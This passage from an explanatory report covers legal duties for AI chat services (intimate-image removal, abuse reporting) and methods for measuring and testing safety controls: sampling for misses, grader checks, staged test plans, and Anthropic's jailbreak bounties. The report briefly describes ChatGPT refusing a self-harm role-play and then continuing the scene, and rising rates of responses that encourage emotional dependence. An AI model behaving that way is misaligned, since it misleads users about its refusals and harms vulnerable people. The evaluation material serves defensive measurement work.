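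From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Like the published counts of banned accounts, this number will be hard to interpret, because it depends on how well a service detects distress as well as on how many users are in distress. A service with 200 referrals could therefore be safer or more dangerous than one with 2,000.

### Removing intimate images within 48 hours

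The US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires covered platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone they have authorised. The request must be in writing and include a signature, enough information to find the image, a statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies within the same 48 hours.

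The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced these rules since 19 May 2026. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC says the law also protects people without an account. It recommends that platforms number every request and tell the requester whether they removed the image and, if not, why. If each image counted as a separate violation, a platform that ignored 100 valid requests could owe about $5.3 million.

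The law gives platforms an incentive to remove pictures. It protects a platform from legal claims if it takes down a lawful picture in good faith, but the platform can face a penalty for leaving up an unlawful one. The Act gives people no right to contest the removal of their lawful pictures. Operators should still offer an appeal, because people can misuse removal requests, as they can shared hash lists.

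The UK's Online Safety Act has a less exact general rule, requiring the services it covers to take down illegal content swiftly once they know about it. In February 2026 the government announced plans for a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images there too.

### When an AI service is a covered platform

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers platforms that serve the public and either primarily provide a forum for user content or, in the regular course of business, publish, host or make available nonconsensual intimate images.

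The FTC has applied this definition to AI tools. In May, the FTC (2026) warned 12 companies whose tools undress people in photographs, because the companies appeared to have no way for victims to request removal. In its model letter, the FTC (2026) says its staff have reason to believe that the recipient is a covered platform and has failed to comply. The letter doesn't specify which part of the definition applies and is not a formal determination that the recipient broke the law.

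Whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers a general chat assistant probably depends on what happens to an image after the model makes it. If only the user who asked for the image can see it, the service hardly looks like a forum, but a public gallery would make it look more like one. Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained* warns that even a service built on a text model may be covered if users can store or share images through it, for example in a document library.

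The word "primarily" makes it unclear which services the definition covers. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reads the definition as applying to each service separately, so a gallery could be covered even if sharing images is a small part of the company's business. It adds that nobody knows how broadly the FTC will interpret "service". The National Law Review describes an exception for services that consist mainly of preselected content, but that exception doesn't fit a model that generates new content each time well.

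An operator with any image-sharing feature should set up a process for reporting and removing images, because a form and a few hours of staff time cost much less than losing a legal dispute. But removal duties do little when a tool gives the image only to the abuser, since the victim can't report a picture she doesn't know exists.

### Reporting abuse images and serious incidents

US federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they actually know about it. The duty covers realistic AI-generated images and altered pictures of identifiable children. After reporting, the provider must keep the reported material for a year. Penalties apply to knowing and wilful failures. The maximums are lower for providers with fewer than 100 million monthly users, at $600,000 for a first failure and $850,000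 for later ones.

For serious incidents in the EU, the first duty falls on the model provider. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice turns this into deadlines for a first report:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
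- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health

Complaints usually go to the operator, and the provider can't report a harm it hasn't heard about. Their contract should therefore specify whom the operator must tell and how quickly.

A similar reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems will come later. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, high-risk obligations now start in December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for systems covered by product safety law. An ordinary chat assistant is not normally high-risk, but one that grades students' work could be.

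The EU's Digital Services Act also requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to promptly inform the police. Lawyers can dispute whether a chat assistant is a hosting service, but an operator that stores users' conversations should not assume that it isn't. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, OpenAI applied its own threshold for informing the police.

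### Monitoring without reading everything

The US reporting law does not require providers to search for abuse material. If it did, courts could treat the searches as government searches and exclude the evidence. Because searching is voluntary, a provider that searches carefully takes on more reporting work than one that doesn't search.

The EU has struggled with the same conflict for years. Member states backed away from compulsory detection in November 2025, according to The Star's *EU states back away from forcing Big Tech to detect and remove* (2025). They preferred to have services assess their risks, take preventive measures and check content voluntarily. Voluntary scanning of private messages still needs an exception from EU confidentiality rules, which the European Union's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) addresses.

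That text concerns messaging between people, which probably doesn't include conversations with a model. The example company's checks would therefore fall mainly under general data protection law, which requires a legal basis, a defined purpose and limited storage. Checking every response automatically and having people read only the flagged ones is easier to justify than keeping everything for staff to browse.

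Deletion schedules need an exception for reported content. If the example company deletes flagged conversations after 30 days, it will destroy content that US law requires it to keep for a year, unless someone marks it for preservation when making the report.

### Why testers can't simply try it

The most direct way to test whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse material is to ask for it, but if the model complies, the tester has created an illegal image, even if no real child was involved. INHOPE, a network of hotlines that take reports of such images, notes in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that generative tools can make realistic material without an existing photograph of a child.

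US federal law has no general exemption for safety testers. In the EU, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the new ban allows a "without right" defence under national law, so the same test could be lawful in one member state and criminal in another. The UK government proposed a clearer solution in November 2025. Its amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act would allow authorised developers and child protection organisations to carry out such tests on models.

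Without such authorisation, an operator can still test its input classifier by sending it forbidden requests with the image model disconnected. It can also check separately that its image classifiers recognise children in ordinary photographs and nudity in lawful pictures of adults. Neither test shows what the model would generate if a request got through, which is a good reason to give trusted testers legal protection.

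### The argument over a duty of care

A duty of care is broader than most of these laws, which require a specific action after a specific event. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes a federal duty for chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, run safety tests and publish the results.

The advocacy group points out that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children, and that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments. It also argues that companies profit from keeping young users engaged. One of its examples is ChatGPT for Teens, which the non-profit Common Sense Media rated an "unacceptable risk" in October because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. The group thinks a legal duty to test would probably have led OpenAI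 to catch this. That is plausible for faults that routine tests can find, but less so for those nobody thought to test for, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

In June 2026 several US states subpoenaed OpenAI in an inquiry into the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" and said it already had protective measures. A subpoena demands evidence and doesn't establish wrongdoing. Still, the inquiry gives some support to opponents of a new law, since states can evidently investigate chatbot companies without one.

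A stronger objection is that a vague duty could make services worse for the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose the threat of lawsuits leads the example company to treat a missed harm as 999 times as bad as a wrong block, instead of 99 times. Its blocking threshold would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and many more lonely students would get a fixed message when they wanted to talk. Hindsight adds to the pressure, because after a suicide almost any earlier sad remark looks like a warning.

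Lawsuits also come late. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that families have sued over teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October, and its technology will probably continue under licence. A right to sue is worth less when the defendant has no money. There is therefore a stronger case for requiring tests before launch, with published results, than for relying on courts. Required tests also make it clearer to companies what they must do. A general duty would still be useful for harms missing from the list, if it also counts needless refusals as a failure of care.

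### One image and several clocks

Suppose the example company has added an image editor and a public gallery, open to users in the US, the UK and the EU. At 20:00 on Monday 14 December 2026, a school in California phones to say that the gallery contains a realistic nude image of a 16-year-old pupil. An employee opens the link at 20:10 and sees that the school is right.

The pupil also uses the assistant, which here counts as a companion chatbot. At 22:10 she tells it that she wants to die. Her parent submits a signed removal request at 09:00 on Tuesday. On Wednesday a hospital treats her for serious self-harm. On Thursday the company tells its model provider, which has signed the EU code.

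| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| UK removal | The school's call, Monday 20:00 | Swiftly, under the general rule |
| US report of abuse material | The employee sees the image, Monday 20:10 | As soon as reasonably possible, so that night |
| US preservation | The company submits its report on Monday night | Keep the content until 14 December 2027 |
| California crisis referral | The pupil's message, Monday 22:10 | In the same conversation |
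| TAKE IT DOWN Act | The parent's valid request, Tuesday 09:00 | Thursday 17 December, 09:00 |
| EU code of practice | The provider learns of the injury and the model's possible role, Thursday | First report by 1 January 2027 |
| EU ban | Nothing; it already applies | Adequate safeguards since 2 December |

The school's phone call does not start the 48-hour clock, because it is not a signed written request from the pupil or someone authorised to act for her. Waiting for one would still be a serious mistake, since the company already knows about the image. So would spending Monday night debating whether the gallery makes the company a covered platform.

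The engineer should take the image out of public view at once without destroying the only copy. The company needs a store for this material that few employees can open and that is exempt from the normal deletion schedule.

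## Measuring the control on live traffic

Most legal deadlines start only when somebody notices a harmful output. The example service still shows its users about 69 harmful responses a day. Its operator sees only 1,181 blocked responses and a few complaints, so it has to estimate how many harmful responses reach users.

### Ten metrics and how to game them

A small operator can run the control with ten metrics. Each should inform a decision, or it isn't worth a reviewer's time. Staff who are judged by a metric can often improve it without making anyone safer, so the table includes an easy way to do that for each metric.

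| Metric | Formula | Decision it informs | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shown | Harmful responses shown ÷ all responses shown | Whether to restrict or expand a feature | Narrow the definition of harm |
| Estimated detection rate | Harmful responses caught ÷ (caught + estimated misses) | Whether to replace a checker | Look for misses where there are few |
| Precision | Correct flags ÷ all flags | Whether a flag needs a second check | Flag only obvious cases |
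| Wrongful-block rate | Harmless responses blocked ÷ all harmless responses | Whether to raise the threshold | Replace blocks with useless answers |
| Exposure | People reached, or tokens displayed, before the block | How much text to hold back when streaming | Count only logged-in viewers |
| Time to detect | Time from first display to first flag or report | Staffing and alerts | Start the clock when a reviewer opens the case |
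| Time to contain | Time from first flag or report to the end of further exposure | Which features the on-call engineer can switch off | Declare containment after a partial fix |
| Repeat rate per account | Warned accounts that offend again within 30 days ÷ all warned accounts | Whether warnings work | Ban sooner and treat returning users as new |
| Appeal reversal rate | Bans overturned ÷ appeals decided | Whether reviewers ban too readily | Reject appeals by default |
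| Reviewer agreement | Items with matching labels ÷ items that two people labelled | Whether the policy is clear enough | Choose easy items |

With both checkers running, the example service shows users about 7 harmful responses per 100,000. Its detection rate is 93%, its precision 79% and its wrongful-block rate 0.025%. Precision is fairly easy to measure, since reviewers only need to read a sample of blocked responses. The operator can estimate the wrongful-block rate from the same sample, because nearly all responses are harmless and the operator knows the total number of responses.

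Prevalence and exposure can differ greatly. A faked image in a public gallery counts as one harmful output, even if 5,000 people open it before the operator removes it.

The appeal reversal rate is hard to interpret even when nobody manipulates it. Anthropic (2025) reports that it reversed its decision in 1,500 of 36,000 appeals (4.2%) in the second half of 2024 and in about 1,000 of 35,000 (2.9%) in the first half of 2025. The rate for the second half of 2025 was 3.3%. The drop from 4.2% could mean that Anthropic banned fewer people by mistake or that its appeal reviewers became stricter. A second reviewer who rechecks old appeals without seeing the first decision could tell the two apart.

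### Why a count of blocks proves little

Suppose the example service runs only its first checker and blocks everything it flags. One month the daily count of blocks rises by about 16%. At least three different changes could have caused it:

| What changed | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Total blocks | Harmful responses shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 950 | 4,995 | 5,945 | 50 |
| Harmful output doubles | 1,900 | 4,990 | 6,890 | 100 |
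| The operator lowers the threshold (detection 96%, false positives 0.6%) | 960 | 5,994 | 6,954 | 40 |
| The classifier worsens (detection 80%, false positives 0.61%) | 800 | 6,094 | 6,894 | 200 |

The three totals are almost the same, but the number of harmful responses shown ranges from 40 to 200. A manager who assumed that more blocks meant better protection would be wrong in two of the three cases.

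Reading 300 of the blocked responses helps show whether harmful output has increased. Reviewers would expect to find about 83 harmful responses if harmful output had doubled, 41 if the threshold had fallen and 35 if the classifier had worsened. A sample of 300 is too small to distinguish the last two cases, but the operator should already know whether anyone changed the threshold.

In 2024, Microsoft's monitoring dashboard for Azure OpenAI showed the number and rate of blocked requests and the severity of flagged content. Qiyang (2024), in *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*, recommends using these trends to adjust the filter and warns that filtering should not harm legitimate use. That is good advice, but the dashboard did not measure how much harmful content the filters missed or how many legitimate requests they blocked, so an operator had to sample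 traffic to follow it.

The dashboard's count of potentially abusive users has a similar weakness. Microsoft's system selects either every user whose abuse score is above a threshold or the *N* users with the highest scores. If it uses a fixed *N*, the count stays the same however much abuse there is.

### What a clean sample proves

Misses are the hardest to measure because nothing in the log marks them. The first checker leaves 994,055 responses a day unflagged. Reviewers could read a random sample of 3,000 of them and find nothing harmful.

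The rule of three approximates the calculation behind the 299 clean regression runs. After *n* clean samples, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Here *n* is 3,000, so the limit is 0.1%. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the same rule in reverse. In 100,000 samples, a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

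A limit of 0.1% sounds reassuring, but 0.1% of 994,055 is about 994 missed responses a day. The checker catches 950, so its true detection rate could be as low as

950 / (950 + 994) ≈ 49%.

A clean sample of 3,000 is compatible with the operator's belief that the detection rate is 95%, but it is also likely when the checker is mediocre. If the detection rate were 80%, the checker would miss 237 responses a day, and about half of all samples of this size would still be clean.

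Reading 3,000 responses at two minutes each takes 100 hours. The operator could spread the work over a month by reading 100 a day. The limit would still be about 0.1%, because it depends almost entirely on how many responses people read rather than how many the service generates.

Proving a detection rate above 90% this way would take about 28,000 clean responses. Even a checker that catches 95% would probably fail that test, since a sample that size would contain one or two of its misses on average.

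### Sampling by score band

Reviewers can find more misses by reading responses that scored just under the blocking threshold, where many misses probably fall. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when ChatGPT fails to block something it should have, the classifier has usually underestimated the severity.

Suppose 40 of the example service's 50 daily misses are among the 10,000 unflagged responses with the highest scores. A random 2,000 of those should contain about 8. To turn the results into a total, the operator multiplies each band's harmful share by the number of responses in the band and adds the results:

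estimated misses = Σ *N* × (*k* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of responses in a band, *n* the number that reviewers read and *k* the number they found harmful.

| Score band | Responses (*N*) | Read (*n*) | Harmful (*k*) | Estimated misses | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 40 | about 80 |
| Everything lower | 984,055 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | about 2,950 |

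The estimate is 40 misses, which gives a detection rate of 950/990, or 96%. The reviewers read 3,000 responses, as before, and learned far more about the band where most of the misses are. But the upper limit on misses outside that band is higher, because only 1,000 responses cover the rest of the traffic. Reporting 96% without that limit would hide most of the uncertainty.

The size of the low band also makes the total sensitive to a single label. One response marked harmful among the 1,000 sampled would add 984 misses to the estimate and cut the estimated detection rate to 48%. With only 10 real misses in that band, the chance of drawing one is about 1%. Such a label is much more likely to come from a reviewer who wrongly marks 1 harmless response in 1,000 as harmful. A second person should check every harmful label from the low band, and the operator should report the two bands separately.

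To show that the low band has no more than 50 misses a day, reviewers would have to read about 59,000 responses and find no misses. A language model could read the responses first and pass anything suspicious to people, but the operator would then have to measure what that model misses.

When the service runs both checkers, it also shows users the 4,764 responses a day that the first checker flagged and the second cleared. These form a third band, with 19 harmful responses. A sample of 1,000 from this band should contain about 4 harmful responses, so this part of the estimate needs little work.

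### What score bands leave out

Bands based on the classifier's score are poor at finding harm that the classifier misses entirely. The polite extortion messages described earlier might all score near zero. Complaints, or a different kind of detector, can lead reviewers to such cases. The operator shouldn't extrapolate a total from complaints, though, since nobody knows what share of victims complain.

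Other harms are too rare to measure by sampling. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its sampling at about 1 in 200,000 messages, which would be five responses a day in the example service. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also found individual prompts for which a model produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts.

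That paper's remedy is importance sampling. Researchers generate answers with a second model that produces harm more often, then reduce the weight of each harmful answer by how much more likely the second model was to write it than the real model was. For example, if the second model gives a harmful answer one time in ten and is 1,000 times more likely to write those answers than the real model, the estimate for the real model is 1 in 10,000. The method requires the probabilities that both models assign to the text, so it suits model providers and operators who run open models.

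Sampling for misses also intrudes on users' privacy, because people have to read conversations that nothing has flagged. An operator can remove names and show reviewers only the exchange they need. It can also sample only users who have agreed, but they may discuss less sensitive things than those who refused.

### When reviewers disagree

All these estimates assume that reviewers can recognize harm. In October 2025, OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses to people in serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time.

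Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If each clinician rated half the responses undesirable, chance alone would give 50%, and an observed 74% would give a kappa of 0.48. If each rated only a fifth undesirable, chance would give 68%, and kappa would be just 0.19. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair" but doesn't give the shares needed for this calculation.

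Raw agreement is even less useful when harm is rare. Suppose two people read the 2,000 responses from just below the threshold and each marks 8 as harmful, with only 4 in common. They agree on 99.6% of the sample, but on only 4 of the 12 responses that either marked as harmful.

The two reviewers' disagreement changes the result. Counting only the 4 shared cases gives 20 misses a day and a detection rate of 98%, while counting all 12 gives 60 misses a day and a rate of 94%. The operator should report that range. A third reviewer should decide the disputed cases and add the instructive ones to the written policy.

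### OpenAI's estimates of suicidal planning and psychosis

OpenAI published its estimates of distress among ChatGPT users in October 2025, after it had updated GPT-5 to respond better to them. The "hard test" scores come from separate sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in substandard responses on live traffic | Hard test score, before and after |
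|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicidal thoughts or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50%, 97% |

The first two columns of figures measure how many users show signs of distress, not how much output is harmful. A suicidal user who gets an excellent reply is still counted. OpenAI reports how far the rate of substandard responses fell but not the starting rate, so a 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

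The definitions also differ within the suicide row. The user figure covers explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't give the number of such messages per user.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures this low. The reason is that false positives easily outnumber real cases. If *a* is the share of responses that a classifier flags, *d* its detection rate and *f* its false-positive rate, then

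prevalence = (*a* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

The example service's first checker flags 0.5945% of responses. With *d* = 95% and *f* = 0.5%, the formula gives the correct prevalence of 0.1%. If the operator estimated *f* as 0.55% instead, the result would be 0.047%, less than half the true figure. OpenAI doesn't publish *d* or *f* for its estimates, so outsiders can't calculate how far off those estimates might be.

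The hard test scores have caused a different misunderstanding. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* correctly calculates that the 0.15% of 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people, but then reports that OpenAI admits its tools fail to direct people to helplines 9% of the time. That figure appears to come from the 91% score on the hard test, which covered desired behaviour in general. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, and both its announcement and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warn that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

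OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February, but gave no new estimate of how many were in distress. Multiplying the old percentage by the new total would assume that neither the users nor their conversations had changed.

### Harmful responses from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4

Newer figures from OpenAI do count responses. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often four versions of ChatGPT's "Thinking" models produced forbidden content between August 2025 and March 2026. These are some of their rates per 100,000 responses:

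| Type of content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content about minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

These numbers are unusually informative for a provider to publish, and several are unflattering. Emotional reliance, here meaning responses that encourage unhealthy dependence, rose from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4. The harassment rate for GPT-5.4 is about 1 in 1,600, so the example service's invented prevalence of 1 in 1,000 for all harms is at least plausible.

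The team analysed about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 and 200,000 for each earlier version. GPT-5.2's self-harm rate of 5.0 per 100,000 represents about ten responses, so the decline to 3.7 for GPT-5.4 could easily be chance. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses, and if it wrongly flagged 4 harmless ones in every 100,000, those errors could account for GPT-5.4's entire self-harm rate.

The sample also leaves out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, along with business customers, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. People may well use Temporary Chats for what they least want anyone to read. The figures therefore describe a large part of ChatGPT's traffic and could be too low or too high for the rest.

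### Drift after a model update

The rate for hate rose more than threefold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, halved with GPT-5.2, then doubled with GPT-5.4. Someone who compared only two neighbouring versions could conclude that OpenAI's safety work was succeeding or failing, depending on which two they chose.

The model may not have caused all of that change. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest changes were between models. Users had different conversations in different weeks, and OpenAI also changed system prompts during that time. An operator that measures for one week before an update and one week after can easily mistake a change in its users for an effect of the new model.

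Random variation adds to the problem. The example service's reviewers might find 8 misses in one monthly sample and 16 in the next. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about 15% of the time. The operator should investigate the increase without announcing a trend.

Three comparisons can help find the cause:

- Running the current classifier on a fixed set of labelled responses shows whether the classifier or its threshold has changed.
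- Having today's reviewers relabel responses from six months ago, without seeing the old labels, shows whether their standards have shifted.
- Sending the same prompts to the old and new models shows what the update changed.

If none of these turns up a difference, the traffic has probably changed. The fixed set also needs new examples over time, because a classifier can keep a perfect score on old examples and still miss newer insults.

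Changing the definition or grader creates an artificial jump in the trend. OpenAI says its future estimates of distress may not be comparable with its past ones for this reason. An operator can mostly avoid this problem by measuring the same month with both the old and new methods and marking the change on its charts.

Updates can also affect harms they weren't meant to address. According to the addendum, OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 raised its hard test score for mental health from 27% to 93%, while its score for extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. A decline this small may be noise, but an operator that measured only the category it had tried to improve would miss a larger one too.

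### When the clock starts

Measured times to detect and contain an incident depend heavily on who chooses when the clock starts. Common Sense Media tested the parental alerts in ChatGPT's teen mode by discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm and eating disorders from more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. No alerts arrived, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

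OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent and teenager link their accounts, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media answered that some links had been active long enough, and that it received alerts only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. Both replies appear in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters.

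OpenAI's explanation may account for some of the missing alerts, but the setup delay it describes is a gap in protection as well as a flaw in the test. A parent who links an account because they are worried tonight needs alerts to work the same night. The measured alert time should therefore start at the first dangerous message and include the hours of setup.

A median time to detect can also hide missed alerts. Suppose an operator runs ten test conversations, gets an alert within ten minutes in four of them and gets none in the other six. If it counts only the alerts that arrived, its median time to detect is at most ten minutes. Parents need to know the share of cases that produce an alert within an hour, which here is 40%. When teen mode launched in August, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed both the delay and the share of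 missed alerts as unknown.

The log should also record separately when a message was automatically flagged and when a person read it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that can't keep up with the messages it has to read. A service with that kind of backlog could flag a message within a second and still leave the user without help for days.

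### Comparing companies that define harm differently

Few providers publish enough for a comparison. Anthropic says it monitors the prevalence of particular harms in Claude's traffic, but its description of that work gives no rates. Standard reporting templates don't solve the problem either. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under that law, and notes that the EU's templates don't always suit such a service.

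Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, sent the same 10,000 prompts to 15 models from four companies. The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations from 2023 and 2024. Because companies differ in what content they permit, Sheahan and Carroll did not use OpenAI's own categories. They asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag anything it considered misaligned.

This holds every model to the same standard, but the judge is an OpenAI model. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may favour related models. When they repeated the test with OpenAI's o3 as judge, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order, but the two OpenAI judges could share a bias. Better evidence comes from a ranking made with Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic developed. The two rankings had 11 models in common and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. A strong bias towards OpenAI's models therefore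 seems unlikely, though both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts, rather than rare and dangerous output.

Two companies could make their published rates easier to compare by labelling the same set of responses. Suppose company A finds 20 harmful responses in a shared set of 10,000 and company B finds 50. B's definition is then about two and a half times as broad, so a reported prevalence of 0.02% at A and 0.05% at B could describe equally safe services. This ratio is only a rough guide because it depends on the mix of harms in the set. The companies would need to recalculate it for each category and whenever either of them changed its policy.

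## Testing the control before release and from outside

An operator who monitors live traffic finds harmful output only after users have received it. The operator can find some of it sooner by testing the service before each release, and outsiders can test the service without seeing its logs. Because testers choose what to send, neither kind of test measures how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

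### A test plan in six stages

Suppose the example company wants to move to its provider's newer model. It plans to run the cheapest tests first, since there is little point in paying an expert to attack a service that fails on homework questions.

| Stage | What the team sends | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary requests | 3,000 recent requests, without personal details | At most 3 wrong blocks |
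| 2. Sensitive but legitimate requests | 200 requests about subjects such as suicide, drugs and bullying | At least 190 useful answers |
| 3. Plainly forbidden requests | A harmful counterpart to each stage 2 request, and 300 requests for the worst material the team can lawfully test | At least 190 of the 200 stopped, and all of the 300 |
| 4. Long conversations | 50 scripts of 40 messages in which the trouble starts late | No harmful response shown |
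| 5. Other languages and media | Stages 2 and 3 again in Polish, written by Polish speakers, and with uploaded pictures | The same marks |
| 6. Expert attack | Whatever two specialists can devise in 40 hours each | No method that works across many requests |

These samples give very different levels of assurance. By the rule of three, stopping all 300 of the worst requests puts the failure rate on similar requests below about 1%. Fifty clean conversations only put the failure rate on similar conversations below about 6%, so the evidence is weakest for the stage that most resembles a lonely student spending an evening with the diary feature.

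Before reading any answers in stage 2, the team should write down what a good answer needs. If a user says a friend has made suicidal remarks, for example, the reply might need to give a crisis line and ask whether the friend is safe now. Without these written requirements, a grader can easily accept any reply that sounds kind.

### Testing the model and the service separately

The team should run the test plan on the model alone and again through the app, as a user would. Suppose two candidate models each get 500 harmful requests. The first writes 20 harmful responses and the filters stop 18, while the second writes 120 and the filters stop 118. Users would see 2 harmful responses from either model, so testing only through the app would rate them equally. During a filter outage, however, users would see all 120 from the second model, compared with 20 from the first.

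A model and the service built on it are easy to confuse because they often share a name. A low rate of harmful answers from "Fable 5", for example, could be due to the model, its separate classifiers or both.

Some faults appear only in the whole service, so a test of the model alone would miss them. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of prompts, classifiers, settings and interface features, with no model of its own. *ChatGPT for Teens*, by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, gives two examples of such faults. When testers played a teenager who was hearing voices after four days without sleep, the app interrupted to ask which of two responses they preferred. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked for an App Store rating.

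### Checking the automated grader

A test plan this size produces thousands of responses, so a language model usually does the first grading. It can badly misjudge responses that begin well. In one of the Institute's tests, ChatGPT said it wouldn't role-play someone threatening to harm themselves with a gun, then continued the scene in the next sentence, so a grader that looked for a refusal would have passed the response.

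People should therefore read a sample of the passes as well as the failures. Suppose the grader passes 480 of 500 responses and fails 20. Reviewers find that 5 of the 20 failed responses were harmless. They also read 100 of the passes and find 3 harmful responses, which suggests about 14 among all 480. The best estimate is 29 harmful responses in total, nearly half of which the grader missed.

Expert judgement also needs checking. At least three experts reviewed the responses to each of the Institute's mental health prompts, but the Institute did not calculate how often its raters agreed.

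### The UK AI Security Institute's principles

In *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan for judging safeguards against misuse. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, collects evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies its conclusion that all this is enough. The institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* explains that the plan is structured this way because clear problem statements have driven progress in other parts of machine learning.

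The first step, and the easiest to skip, is to write a requirement specific enough to test, such as "A user who makes ten attempts gets a bullying message about a named person less than 5% of the time." "The filter resists bullying requests" is too vague to test. The operator has to write the requirement before testing, because otherwise it can choose one that fits the result.

Test results alone don't determine how much risk remains. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough (unrelated to the Anthropic alerts of the same name). In the example, a developer has experts attack the safeguards, estimates the effort they need, and uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how much misuse that effort would deter. The estimate of deterred misuse is much harder to check than the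 estimate of effort, because few people who give up on misuse report it.

### Anthropic's analysis of its biological safeguards

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) goes through similar steps for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy required its models to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" them. The company had no reliable statistics from which to set a numerical target, so it interpreted the requirement as a duty to find the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way.

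Anthropic assumed that someone without training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and a universal jailbreak that left the model's answers accurate and detailed. The safeguards were real-time classifiers, slower offline monitoring, manual vetting of exempt users, a bounty for jailbreaks, outside threat intelligence and a plan for quick repairs.

The main evidence was mixed in quality:

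| Test | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public challenge with eight chemical weapons questions | Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, 4 answered all eight | Anthropic tested earlier classifiers, and deployed smaller ones |
| Two public sets of biology questions | The classifiers blocked 64.6% and 72.3% | The sets leave out the most dangerous questions, so Anthropic did not expect 100% |
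| Known attacks on 25 harmful biology questions | They blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples | There were only 25 underlying questions |
| Attacks that had worked in an earlier bounty | They blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for an earlier system | Attackers adapt |
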